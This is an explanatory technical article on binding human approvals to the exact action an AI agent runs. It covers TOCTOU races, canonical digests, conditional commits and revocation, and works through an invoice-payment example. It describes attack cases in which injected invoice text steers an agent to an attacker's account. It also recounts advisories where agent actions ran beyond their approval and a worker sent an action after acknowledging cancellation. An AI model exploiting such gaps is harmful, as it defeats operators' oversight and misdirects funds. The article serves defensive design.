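# Payload binding and atomic commit: making an approval cover exactly the action that runs

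## How an approval and an action come apart

Payload binding and atomic commit are two techniques for making sure that the action an AI agent carries out is the one somebody approved. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so its output can change a database, send a message or move money. The riskier tools often require approval. The agent proposes an action, a person or a written policy decides whether it may run, and the software runs it. But the action runs after the approval, usually with several programs in between, and nothing guarantees that the two match. Payload binding ties an approval to one fully specified request, so that it can't be used for any other. Atomic commit joins the last check of the approval and the change itself in one indivisible step. In the 1970s, writers on operating-system security had already described a version of the problem these techniques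 address.

### Invoice 4711

Suppose a company's agent handles incoming invoices. A supplier emails invoice 4711 for 8,400 euros, and the agent proposes to pay it. A manager approves the payment on Monday, and it runs on Thursday. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows an invoice with the same number through an agent's workflow, but that agent's main task is smaller. It changes the invoice's status in a database from pending to paid. The example here adds a manager and a bank transfer, which allow more time for things to go wrong.

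The agent reads the invoice and writes a structured request to pay the supplier 8,400 euros for invoice 4711. The *payload* is the full content of the requested action: the operation, its target, its arguments and anything in the environment that changes what the action does. For example, if the request names only the supplier and the payment service looks up the bank account, the account number in the supplier's record is part of the payload even though it isn't in the request.

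Next the manager reads a summary on a screen and presses a button. An *approval* is a decision by a person or a policy that an action may run, and *authorisation* is the resulting permission. The manager's decision depends on facts, such as that the invoice is still unpaid and that the supplier's record is the one the company checked last month. Each of these facts is a *premise* of the approval, even if nobody writes it down.

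On Thursday the agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools, sends the request, and a connector translates it into a call that the payment service accepts. A well-designed runtime checks the approval again before sending the request. This is a *preflight check*, meaning one made before the request reaches its destination, so its result may be out of date when the request arrives.

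The payment service then records the transfer. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses *sink* for the component that makes an effect durable, here the payment service, and *commit boundary* for the last point at which the system can still withhold the effect. After that point, the company can only try to get its money back. If the service's response gets lost, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may pay the supplier twice. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the agent sends with the request so that a retry does not repeat the effect.

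Every step along this path can work correctly and the company can still make a payment that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of local signals: the agent emits a well-formed operation, the connector dispatches it, the service returns success, and the next task starts. These signals show progress, but they don't establish that what happened is what the manager agreed to.

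### Two failures

A *binding mismatch* occurs when the action that runs lies outside what the approval covered, even if nothing changed in between. In Monday's example, the supplier's record and the invoice could be unchanged on Thursday, and the manager could still want the invoice paid, but the request pays invoice 4712 instead because the model copied the wrong line. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the only approval on file permits a change to support ticket 42. The approval is still live and neither ticket has changed since it was given, but the request is to change ticket 99, which the approval does not cover.

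Suppose instead that the request is correct in every detail. On Tuesday, somebody edits the bank account in the supplier's record, the supplier sends a corrected invoice for a smaller sum, or the manager hears of a dispute and withdraws the approval. On Thursday, the payment runs as if nothing had changed since Monday. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* failure (TOCTOU, or TOCTTOU in older papers), in which a system checks a fact, the fact changes, and the system acts as if it still held. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the company puts the vendor on a blocklist after the approval, so the payment is no longer authorized even though the caller and the call look the same as before.

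Santos-Grueiro writes the situation at any moment as a pair (σ, c), where σ is the true state of the world, including which approvals are in force, and c is the exact effect that the request would have. An approval, together with its premises, is either valid or invalid for such a pair. In the TOCTOU cases above, Monday's approval is valid for (σ_Monday, c) but invalid for (σ_Thursday, c), because the state has changed while the request has not. In the mismatch, the request would have a different effect, c′, and the approval was already invalid for (σ_Monday, c′). σ has not changed, so checking it for changes will not reveal the mismatch.

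So a check that catches one failure can miss the other. Checking on Thursday that the manager's approval is still in force won't catch the wrong invoice number, and comparing the outgoing request word for word with the approved one won't catch a withdrawn approval. Different TOCTOU failures also need different checks. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a software deployment whose only approval is then revoked. The software, its destination and its specification stay the same, so a test for whether the resource has changed passes and the deployment goes ahead. Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Of 17 fixed security advisories that he collected from three agent products, 12 needed no intervening change and five involved one.

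Binding mismatches and TOCTOU failures are not always easy to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues consider a database with a trigger, a rule that runs automatically whenever a certain record changes. The agent marks invoice 4711 as paid, as approved, and the trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. If the trigger already existed on Monday, this is best counted as a binding mismatch, because the trigger is part of the environment that determines what the request does, and the approval did not cover it. If an administrator installed the trigger on Tuesday, the notification is the result of a TOCTOU failure.

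### The file race

TOCTOU failures have a long history in operating systems, and most of the literature is about files. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) traces the description of the problem to McPhee, who wrote in 1974 of an interval between a validity check and the operation connected with it, during which someone can deliberately change what the check relied on. The standard treatment is *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996).

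The Unix operating system lets certain programs run with the administrator's powers, whoever starts them. Such a program sometimes has to write to a file on behalf of an ordinary user, and it must not write anywhere that the user could not. It therefore makes two calls to the operating system, first to check whether the user may write to the file with a given name, and then to open the file with that name. Between the two calls, the user can delete the harmless file that was checked and attach its name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file, and the operating system allows it because the program has the administrator's powers. Bishop and Dilger report that several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw.

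They identify two conditions that must both hold for the flaw to be exploitable. The program must rely on the result of an earlier check for some interval, and an untrusted party must be able to change what the program relies on during that interval. A program with a gap between check and use is safe from this attack if the file lies in a directory that no attacker can alter. The second condition is easy to meet because a file name is a set of directions. The operating system follows them again each time, through one directory after another, and anyone who can alter one of those directories can change where they lead. Tsafrir and colleagues call the link between names and files "mutable by design". A payment request has the same weakness if it names a supplier but leaves the account to be looked up on the day of payment.

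One classic remedy is to hold a stable reference to the object. When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system gives it a file descriptor, a number that stays attached to that file whatever later happens to its name. Bishop and Dilger explain that if both the check and the use go through the descriptor, no other process can redirect the program to a different file. But the file's contents can still change. The descriptor also doesn't settle who may use the file. A user's permission depends on every directory along the path, and Tsafrir and colleagues point out that inspecting only the opened file can give the wrong answer. Similarly, in the invoice example, a permanent record number for the supplier keeps the money from going to another supplier, but somebody can still edit the account in the record, and the number doesn't show whether the manager has changed their mind.

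The other classic remedy is to combine the check and the use in one operation. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, observe that each Unix system call is *atomic*, meaning that the system carries it out as one indivisible step and nothing else can change the facts partway through, but a sequence of calls is not. They propose a new option for the call that opens a file, which would make the operating system apply the ordinary user's permissions when it opens the file.

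Dean and Hu prove that a program cannot manage without that repair, however often it checks, if it can check files only by name and the attacker is fast enough to act between any two calls. Suppose the program makes n checks, mixed in any order with other calls. The attacker puts the good file in place just before each check and the bad file in place just after it. Every check examines the good file and passes. Every other call gets the same bad file, so the program never detects an inconsistency. The same argument applies whenever no one can check a thing and acquire it in a single atomic operation.

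They then tried to make the attack unlikely to succeed rather than impossible. Their program repeats the check and the opening k extra times, each time confirming that it got the same file, so an attacker has to win at least 2k + 1 races. If the attacker wins each race independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about p^(2k+1). With p at one in a hundred and k at 3, that is one in a hundred trillion. About a year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) broke this defence and a strengthened variant, in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. As Tsafrir and colleagues recount, the attackers supplied file names that led through a maze of directories. The maze slowed the program down and let them see how far it had got, which pushed p close to 1. Tsafrir and colleagues later built a version that withstood mazes and much harsher simulated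 attacks. Repetition can still help, then, but it depends on an estimate of how often the attacker loses, and the first such estimate was badly wrong.

### What agents add

The most obvious difference with agents is the longer time between check and action. When Dean and Hu attacked the unprotected file race on a machine of their day, they succeeded 14 times in a million attempts, even after careful tuning. They suspected that the processor nearly always ran both calls without a break. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay between a web agent looking at a page and acting on it at seconds and sometimes more, because the model has to reason in between. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports an average of 1.7 seconds between dependent tool calls in one test environment. Waiting for a human approver can extend the delay to days. Santos-Grueiro found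 that the approval step in LangChain, a software library for building agents, shows the reviewer the state at the time of the request, accepts the approval whenever it comes, and then runs the action without checking again. Over an interval that long, even a colleague's routine correction to the supplier's record can make the action differ from what was approved, without any attacker.

An agent's arguments come from a model, which can write one thing for the approval screen and another for the payment service, whereas the Unix program takes the file name for both calls from one variable. Some of what the model reads also comes from people with an interest in the result. Invoice 4711, for example, comes from outside the company, and a line in it that asks for payment to "our new account" goes into the same model as the company's instructions. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats the agent, its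 prompts and the tool responses as untrusted. His adversary controls some page or tool output and can use it to induce the agent to propose a different effect. The adversary can also delay the workflow after the agent has seen a valid approval, so the same outsider can cause either kind of failure.

In the file race, one operating system kept both the files and the permissions, so a change to that system could join the check to the use. But the manager who approves invoice 4711 does not hold the credential that moves the money. One service stores the approval, while a connector triggers the transfer by presenting a key to the bank, which has no record of the manager. *AID-Guard* (2026), by Tong, Dai and Guo, a design for authorising what agents do, therefore keeps a register of credential holders and checks it again at dispatch. A lock in one service does not freeze the other. The bank can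 keep its own records fixed while it writes, but the manager may revoke the approval in the other service at the same instant. The problem is worse on a web page, since browsers, as Jiang and colleagues note, offer no standard way for an outside program to keep a page from changing while the program decides what to do.

### Five answers

One answer is to bind the approval to the exact request. The system puts the request into *canonical form*, one agreed way of writing it, then computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and attaches the approval to the digest. It often adds a *nonce*, a fresh identifier that makes the approval good for a single use. Another answer is to check authority in the same step as the change. The payment service either confirms the approval as it records the payment or uses up a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for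 one exact effect that the approval service issued beforehand. Zhang and colleagues hold effects back until a check shows that they match the approval. In a database, this means making the changes provisionally, comparing them with what the application approved, and committing them only if the two agree. Where no atomic step exists, Jiang and colleagues shorten the gap by checking the page for changes immediately before the agent acts. A company can also approve a class of actions in advance with a *standing approval*, such as "always allow" or a spending limit, but then nobody decides about invoice 4711 in particular.

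## Binding the approval to the exact request

To bind an approval, the system computes a digest of the request when the manager approves it and another when the request is about to run, and it refuses to act if the two differ. The comparison needs no judgement. Any change to a field that the digest covers breaks the match, whether the model copied the wrong line, an attacker planted an instruction in an email or a connector had a bug. The check also catches changes to those fields that nobody anticipated.

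Verification is also fast. Without network or storage delays, Santos-Grueiro's checker took a median of about 15 microseconds to verify an approval record with three signed claims and about 265 microseconds for one with 66. In another test, he first gave three services approvals that carried only a version number. The services checked each approval at the moment of the write but still accepted approvals that belonged to a different action. He then added the action's identifier and payload digest to the signed approval, a 30-line change, and the services refused all six such attempts. In four of the six, the approval was for the right target and operation, so a check of those two fields alone would have passed.

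### Invoice 4711 in canonical form

Most tools exchange requests in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The same request can be written in JSON in many ways. The agent's runtime may put the supplier first and write the amount as 8400.00, while the connector puts the amount first and writes 8400. Both texts describe the same payment, but their digests differ.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form that removes these differences. It dates from 2020 and is an informational document rather than an Internet standard. Their rules strip the whitespace between elements, sort the names in every object, leave the order of lists alone, write each number in one fixed way and encode the result as UTF-8, a standard way of storing text. The payment then becomes a single line:

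```
{"account":"DE89370400440532013000","amount":8400,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"4711","operation":"pay","supplier":"S-118"}
```

If two programs apply the rules differently, they get different digests and the system refuses a good payment. It is worse if two different requests share one canonical form, because one approval then covers both. This can happen with long numbers. The format stores numbers with about 16 digits of precision, so the account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993, written as JSON numbers, both become 9007199254740992. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such values as text, in quotation marks. They also forbid using the same name twice in an object. Some programs read the first of two "account" entries and others read the last, so the checker could compare one account while the bank pays the other.

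The rules leave text inside quotation marks unchanged. Unicode, the standard list of characters, allows "Müller" to contain either a single ü or a u followed by a separate pair of dots. The two forms look identical on screen but produce different digests, so every program that handles the text has to preserve the original characters.

A system can also avoid needing a canonical form by signing the exact text and passing it along unchanged. JSON Web Signature, an older standard, works this way. But an agent's connector usually translates the request for the service it calls, and the signature on the original text won't match the translated request.

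### Signing on Monday, checking on Thursday

Write C(r) for the canonical form of a request r, and H for the function that computes the digest. On Monday the approval service computes d = H(C(r)). When the manager presses the button, it signs a record:

a = Sign(d, approver, expiry, nonce)

The agent carries this record to the payment service, and the signature prevents the agent from forging one. The approver's name lets the service check that this manager may release 8,400 euros. The expiry, say Friday evening, limits how long the approval can be used. The nonce lets the service refuse a second payment under the same approval.

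On Thursday the payment service, or a gate directly in front of it, receives a request r′ together with a. It verifies the signature and the expiry and checks that the nonce has not been used. Then it computes d′ = H(C(r′)) and pays only if d′ = d. It must compute d′ itself from the request it is about to execute, because if it accepts a digest supplied by the agent, the agent can send Monday's digest with a different request.

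Now suppose somebody edits the supplier's bank account on Tuesday, and the runtime builds Thursday's request from the edited record. The account field is different, so d′ is different, and the service rejects the request even if nobody noticed the edit. This works only because the request contains the account. If the payment service looked up the account on Thursday instead, the digests would match and the money would go to the new account. The runtime therefore has to look up the account and write it into the request before the manager approves.

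If a response is lost, the retry arrives with a nonce that the service has already used. The service can recognise the retry by its idempotency key and return the first result without paying again.

### What payment law and web standards bind

European payment law has required a narrower version of this since 2019. Article 5 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 covers remote electronic payments for which the payer must go through strong authentication, such as confirming in a banking app. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. Because the rule covers only those two facts, a code for 8,400 euros to supplier S-118 would also fit invoice 4712 if it came from the same supplier for the same sum. For a batch of payments, the code need only be specific to the total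 and the payees, so it doesn't fix how much each payee gets.

Web standards for signed requests vary in how much of the request the signature covers. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), which protects access tokens, the strings that programs present to web services in place of a password. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, but a token protected by DPoP works only with a new proof for each request, signed by the program with a private key. The proof contains the request's method (such as POST, which submits data), its address without the query part, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. The service accepts each proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, and can store the identifiers to refuse repeats.

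A DPoP proof leaves out the body of the request, where a payment service usually expects the amount and the account. The same proof would therefore fit two payments to different accounts if both were sent to the same web address. Fett and colleagues left the body out deliberately, to keep DPoP simple and avoid having to convert web messages into one agreed form, though they allow extensions that cover more. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body in transit, but encryption doesn't help if the agent at one end of the connection wrote the wrong account. The agent's program also signs the proof, so it can produce a valid one for whatever it sends.

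The RFC Editor's *RFC 9421* describes a more general way to sign parts of a web message. It can't sign the body directly, so it relies on a separate standard, *Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, 2024), which defines a Content-Digest header containing a digest of the body. Signing this header in effect signs the body, so if the account number changes, the body no longer matches the signed digest. The digest is computed from the body as sent, not from a canonical form, so a connector that only reorders the body's fields also breaks the match. An agent's signature shows only that the agent sent the message. To count as the manager's approval, the signature would have to come from the approval service.

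### Fields that are easy to leave out

A digest protects only what goes into it. For invoice 4711, the obvious fields are the payee's account, the amount and the invoice number. But the company may have several accounts, and if the request leaves the paying account to a default setting, somebody can change that setting and the digest will still match.

Computer commands have more gaps of this kind because much of their effect depends on things outside their text. A command to delete the folder "build" can delete different folders depending on its *working directory*, the folder it starts in. A program also inherits an *environment*, a set of named values that may determine, for example, which server it contacts. One of these values, PATH, lists the folders where the operating system looks for programs, so the same command name can start different programs. If an agent controls several machines,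 a command can run on the wrong one. Even the arguments, the words after a program's name that specify what it should do, may be missing from the approval record or hidden on the approval screen.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists what an approval should cover for several kinds of payload. For a command, it should cover the full list of arguments, the environment, the working directory and the limits on which files, networks and processes the command may touch. For a database instruction, it should cover the parsed instruction and its parameters, the structure of the database at the time, the role the instruction runs under and the set of data it may write. The paper's principle is to bind the approval to the effect the receiving system will produce rather than to the wording of the request, because the same words can have different effects in different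 contexts.

Some fields are present but point to something that can change. The command `sh ./script.sh` runs a script by name, so approving it means little if somebody can rewrite the script afterwards. Including a digest of the script's content in the approval fixes this. Branches in Git, the most common system for keeping versions of code, have the same problem. A *branch* is a name for the latest version in one line of work, so it points to a new version whenever somebody adds a change. A *commit* is one recorded version, and its *hash* is a digest computed from the files and their history. Approving the deployment of a particular commit hash, rather than the branch "release", limits the approval to one set of files, even if the branch changes before deployment.

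Some code review already works this way. When a program asks GitHub, a code-hosting site, to merge a proposed change, it can include the hash of the commit that the reviewer examined. GitHub refuses the merge if the proposal now points to a different commit. Project owners can also have GitHub dismiss earlier approvals when new commits arrive. For his experiments with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro built a release service that also binds the approval to the version the new commit is added to, since a change that is safe on one version may do damage on another.

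### Seventeen advisories

The 17 security advisories for fixed vulnerabilities that Santos-Grueiro collected show which fields real products left out. They concern Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and OpenClaw (an agent that runs commands on its user's machines). He set his inclusion rules before reading the cases. The vendor's advisory or the public vulnerability record had to name a fixed version, an approval (or an allowlist entry or operator policy), and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval, entry or policy. He excluded errors in parsing commands, forged or self-granted approvals, and actions that ran without any approval. He also excluded four cases he considered ambiguous.

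In five cases, something changed between the approval and the action:

| Product | Approved | Ran | The fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | an entry for a tool server | the entry's command after a later edit | whether the entry has changed, which requires a new approval |
| OpenClaw | a command that runs a script | the script with rewritten content | that the script matches a snapshot from the approval |
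| OpenClaw | a command | another program, found through a changed PATH | that the name still leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw | a working directory | the command in another place, after a link changed its target | that the working directory is not a link |
| OpenClaw | a queued action on another machine | the same action after the policy became stricter | that the policy allows the action at delivery |

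The other 12 needed no change in between:

| Product | Approved | Ran | The fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | a command on the screen | the command with hidden arguments | that the installation dialog shows the arguments |
| OpenClaw | a command on an allowlist | a different list of arguments | that the arguments match the command that the policy evaluated |
| OpenClaw | a command on the screen | another program | that the approval matches the exact program and arguments |
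| OpenClaw | one exact command | the same program with other arguments | the arguments, which an "Allow Always" approval now records |
| OpenClaw | a command inside a wrapper | another command in the wrapper | the inner program, which the approval now records |
| OpenClaw | a command in one directory | the command in another directory | the working directory |
| OpenClaw | a file transfer | the transfer on another machine | the machine for which the approval holds |
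| OpenClaw | a run on one machine | the run on another machine | that the approving and the executing machine are the same |
| OpenClaw | a command on the screen | arguments that the screen omitted | that the approval text shows all arguments |
| OpenClaw | a request | the request with a different environment | a digest of arguments, directory and environment |
| Claude Code | a plugin at a fixed commit | the latest version of a branch with the same name | that the commit in use has the fixed hash |
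| Claude Code | a trusted folder | automatic commands from another folder | the link between the two folders |

Arguments were the most common gap among the 12 cases, with four. The program, the folder and the machine were each the gap in two cases, and the environment and the commit in one each. Comparing a digest of the full request at execution would have stopped most of these, but some involve approvals meant for reuse, where requiring an exact match would have meant asking the user again every time. The comparison would not have helped in the two cases where the screen left out arguments, because those arguments were in the request from the start and the digests would have matched. The repairs in both cases change what the approver sees.

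The plugin case shows that choosing a fixed identifier isn't enough either. The user had approved a specific commit, but the software treated the commit's identifier as a branch name and fetched whatever that branch contained. The repaired version compares the hash of what it fetched with the approved hash.

The split between 12 and five seems sound. Vendors labelled four of the five cases, and none of the 12, with the standard catalogue entry for TOCTOU failures. Santos-Grueiro also had a language-model agent apply the same inclusion rules to all 21 candidate cases, and it agreed with him on 18. But the collection can't be used to estimate a failure rate or rank the three products. Thirteen of the 17 cases concern OpenClaw, advisories record only flaws that somebody found and a vendor published, and nobody counted the approvals that worked.

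### Where each value came from

A digest covers all fields in the same way and doesn't record where their values came from. Suppose the model copies an attacker's "new account" from the invoice email into the request, and the manager approves the request without checking the account against the supplier's record. On Thursday the digests match, so the company pays the attacker.

Santos-Grueiro's design, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), addresses this by giving each field its own authority requirement. He uses the term *authority laundering* for cases like the account number, where a value that should have served only as evidence ends up controlling an action. A written policy assigns every field of a request to a class, and CXI refuses any request with a field that the policy doesn't list. Fields that determine the effect can take their values from trusted sources, such as the company's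 own records. They can take a value from untrusted text only through a *typed release*, in which trusted code checks one value and clears it for one particular field. Untrusted text can also go into fields such as comments, where it has no authority.

For invoice 4711, the policy could require the account to come from the supplier's record. The amount could come from the email once trusted code has compared it with the purchase order. The supplier's message, including the word "approved", could safely appear word for word in a comment, but the gate would reject that word as a value for the field that records whether the manager has approved. Making the payment, or repeating it, requires a separate permission that the system uses up before it acts.

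The policy tracks influence as well as copied text. If the email leads the model to pick a different supplier from the company's own list, the characters "S-119" come from a trusted source but the choice came from the email, so the gate rejects it. CXI then ties the permissions for the fields, the effect and the event to one record, the *action manifest*, which contains a digest of the action in canonical form, so a permission for one field or action cannot be used for another.

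Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with checking only that a request has the right format. Over 192 test cases, the format check let unauthorised values reach execution every time, while CXI let none through and still admitted the harmless requests. In a smaller comparison with 20 attacks, three partial versions of the design each stopped between eight and 12, while the full version stopped all 20 and let all six legitimate actions run. Instructions to the model were less dependable. Open-weight models chose an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and in 67 of 300 after he put the field rules into the prompt. For models available only through a provider's interface, the same rules reduced the number from 85 of 400 to zero.

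On 400 tasks in code repositories, the agents completed 231 safely and CXI let no unauthorised action through. Of the other 169, the system could not read the model's output in 73, the proposed change received no authorisation in 61, and the action ran without solving the task in 35. The absence of unauthorised actions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the policy itself defines what counts as unauthorised. If the policy misclassifies a field, the gate will admit a harmful value and the evaluation will not count it as unauthorised.

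Such mistakes are easy to make. Santos-Grueiro audited his own policies for 24 kinds of destination, with 149 fields in total, and initially found 18 faults, nine of them severe. Some policies did not cover payloads that change what an action does, and others allowed too much free text. He corrected the faults, but a company that writes its own policies would have to find its own. Binding an exact request needs no judgement during the check because somebody has already decided which fields matter and which sources to trust.

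### When the request stays the same

The main objection to payload binding is that a request can lose its authority without changing. If the manager withdraws the approval on Wednesday, the digest, signature, expiry and nonce checks still pass on Thursday, and the payment goes through. The queued OpenClaw action is a real example, since the user had approved the action that ran and only the policy had changed.

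Binding more facts to the approval answers part of the objection. If the digest includes the version of the supplier's record, and the payment service reads the current version when it recomputes the digest, the digests won't match if the record has been edited since the approval. The manager's withdrawal can't be in the digest because it happens after the approval service has signed. A shorter expiry reduces the time in which a withdrawn approval still works, but an approval that lasts an hour can't cover a payment made three days later. The payment service therefore has to confirm, as it moves the money, that the approval still stands.

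## Checking authority in the same step as the change

A payment service can confirm an approval as it moves the money by using a *conditional write*, a change that a database makes only if certain facts hold at that moment. Suppose that one database holds the approvals, the supplier records and the payments. The manager's decision on invoice 4711 is approval 3, given when the supplier's record was at version 7. The version number goes up by one with every edit. On Thursday the service runs these steps:

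```
begin transaction
    lock approval 3 and supplier record S-118
    cancel unless approval 3 is in force, unused and covers this payment
    cancel unless record S-118 is still at version 7
    mark approval 3 as used
    record the payment of 8,400 euros for invoice 4711
commit
```

A *transaction* is a group of database operations that take effect together or not at all. The locks prevent anyone else from changing the approval or the record until the transaction ends. If the manager presses "withdraw" while the transaction is running, the withdrawal waits until it ends, and the manager then learns that the payment has gone out. If the manager withdraws the approval first, the transaction detects the withdrawal and cancels.

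A check made separately, before the payment, looks almost the same:

```
if approval 3 is in force and record S-118 is at version 7:
    # the manager can withdraw approval 3 here
    record the payment of 8,400 euros for invoice 4711
```

Here the facts can change between the first line and the last. Checking again just before the payment still leaves a gap after the second check, though a smaller one. Dean and Hu used that gap in their proof about files.

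Putting the check and the write in one transaction isn't always enough either, because many databases by default let other users change a row that a transaction has only read. Santos-Grueiro tested this in LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows, by trying to withdraw an approval between the two steps. Without a lock, the write went ahead after the withdrawal, whereas a lock made the withdrawal wait until the write had finished.

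### When a withdrawal changes nothing else

If the manager withdraws approval 3, only the approval's own record shows it, so a check must read that record. A check made before the commit can be out of date by the time the money moves. This is the strongest argument for putting the check inside the commit.

One alternative is to send every withdrawal to all the components that might act on the approval, so that each can refuse on its own. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when one link in that chain fails. Their agents' calls passed through eight gateways, programs that sit in front of the tools and keep a local copy of each agent's permissions. Two receivers accepted withdrawal notices, and each forwarded them to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked the link between the second receiver and its gateways and left everything else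 running.

The second receiver confirmed receiving and storing the notice, so the withdrawal appeared successful from the sender's side. But its four gateways kept the old permission and let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. Each of those calls wrote a real file or database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. No call went through when the link worked. The proportion, just under half, follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, so it doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

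In another test, Liu and colleagues let an agent choose its own next call after the withdrawal. When the link was blocked, 344 calls passed the gateways and 145 of them changed something. When it was working, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted.

They also give a short proof that nothing done at the sender's end can fix this. The proof compares two situations in which the approval service issues the same withdrawal and the receivers confirm and store it. In the first, every gateway then enforces the withdrawal, while in the second, one gateway never receives it and lets a call through. The records up to the receivers are identical in both, so someone who sees only those records cannot know whether the withdrawal has taken effect.

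Telling the agent to stop has a similar weakness. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a worker program reports that an action is ready, acknowledges an order to cancel, and then sends the action anyway because it was already under way. The system accepted the action, even when it had blocked the worker from starting anything new. It refused the action only after the researchers added a barrier at the sink that rejects work begun under the old authority. They tested only a few scripted cases, but this order of events is ordinary in software that does several things at once.

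A gateway could instead refuse all actions whenever it loses contact with the approval service. That would prevent it from acting on stale permissions, but a network fault would also stop payments that the manager still wants.

### Versions without approvals

Some everyday software already makes changes conditional, though usually on the version of the thing being changed and not on anybody's approval. A web server can label each version of a resource with a tag, called an ETag. A program can send that tag back in an If-Match header when it requests a change, and the server makes the change only if the tag is still current. Otherwise, the server refuses with error 412, "Precondition Failed", as in a worked example in *412 precondition failed*. According to the 2014 specification edited by Fielding, these conditional requests are meant to prevent "lost updates", in which one person accidentally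 overwrites another's changes.

When the agent sends a request with an If-Match header to mark invoice 4711 as paid, the request fails if somebody has corrected the invoice since the agent read it. But the header covers only the resource at the invoice's URL. The supplier's bank account is in a different record, and the manager's approval may be in a different service, so editing the account or withdrawing the approval doesn't change the invoice's ETag.

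Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that sets up servers, networks and databases from a written description, applies a similar check to larger changes. It keeps a snapshot of its last recorded state of those resources. An engineer can generate a plan, have a colleague review it and apply it later. In its tutorial, HashiCorp tells users to apply the saved plan file if they want "exactly these actions". The file records the serial number of the snapshot the plan was based on and an identifier for that snapshot's history. Terraform won't apply the plan unless both match the latest snapshot, according to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*.

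This combines payload binding with a check of one premise. Any new snapshot makes the plan stale, so Terraform can refuse a plan even when nothing meaningful has changed. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on the forum, notes that this can happen after a command that only edits Terraform's own records. Terraform can also accept a plan it should refuse. It compares snapshots, so if somebody alters a server by hand and no new snapshot follows, the serial number still matches. The snapshot also doesn't record whether the colleague who reviewed the plan has since had second thoughts.

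### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro proposes a fuller rule, which he calls *commit-time authorisation*. At the moment of commit there must be at least one complete and current justification for the exact effect, and a complete justification contains five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | For invoice 4711 |
|---|---|
| A live grant | Approval 3 has not expired and the manager has not withdrawn it |
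| Current premises | The supplier's record is still at version 7 |
| Ready dependencies | The comparison with the purchase order has finished |
| A binding to the exact effect | Approval 3 covers this account, amount and invoice |
| An eligible path | Nobody has cancelled the payment run to which the request belongs |

The last item matters most when several agents or attempts work on one task. An agent might prepare the payment in two runs, and the company might cancel one of them. A request from the cancelled run should fail even if it has the right account and a live approval.

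As before, σ is the true state of the world at the moment of commit and c is the exact effect. Let J stand for one justification, meaning one approval together with the evidence that belongs to it. With plain names for the five tests, the rule is:

```
Valid(J, σ, c)  =  Live(J, σ) ∧ Current(J, σ) ∧ Ready(J, σ) ∧ Binds(J, c) ∧ Eligible(J, σ)

c may commit in σ   if and only if   ∃J Valid(J, σ, c)
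```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∃J means "there is at least one J". The payment may go through if a single justification passes all five tests at once. A company may have several people who can approve a payment, so there can be more than one candidate justification. If the first manager withdraws approval and a second manager's approval is still good, the payment is still authorised, but a system that stops at the first failed approval would wrongly refuse it.

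A written policy determines which premises and dependencies each kind of action needs. Evidence must come from the system that owns the fact, so the approval service must confirm the approval and the supplier database must confirm the version. The agent's own account of either is not accepted as evidence. Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate collects the evidence before the request goes out and picks a complete candidate. CommitGate's result is only a preflight check, and the sink then validates the same candidate in the transaction that makes the change.

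How much the rule catches depends on the policy. When he compared the rule with the repairs in the 17 security advisories, he judged that 14 of them check something that every policy must require, such as whether the approval covers the arguments. The other three check a premise that somebody has to remember to declare. One of these is the content of a script that an approved command runs. If the policy left it out, the check at commit would pass and the rewritten script would run.

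### Approval 3 and approval 4

The formula requires one J to pass every test. A system might instead accept different pieces of evidence for different tests. Santos-Grueiro calls this *pooling*, and it can authorise a payment that nobody currently approves.

In the invoice version of his example, the manager gives approval 3 while the supplier's record is at version 7. Somebody then edits the bank account, which brings the record to version 8. A second manager looks at the new record, gives approval 4, and withdraws it an hour later after a phone call to the supplier.

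| | Is the approval in force? | Is its version the current one? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | yes | no |
| Approval 4, given at version 8 | no | yes |

Neither approval justifies a payment to the new account. The first manager never saw the account, and the second approved it but then changed their mind. But a system that checks separately for an approval in force and for evidence for the current version will find approval 3 on the first check and the evidence attached to approval 4 on the second. Both checks pass, so the system pays.

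The faulty test is (∃J Live(J, σ)) ∧ (∃J′ Current(J′, σ)) ∧ …, where J and J′ can be different justifications. The correct test is ∃J (Live(J, σ) ∧ Current(J, σ) ∧ …), which requires a single justification to meet every condition. A programmer could easily write the faulty test by accident, for example by storing approvals in one table and version checks in another, then querying each table for its latest valid entry.

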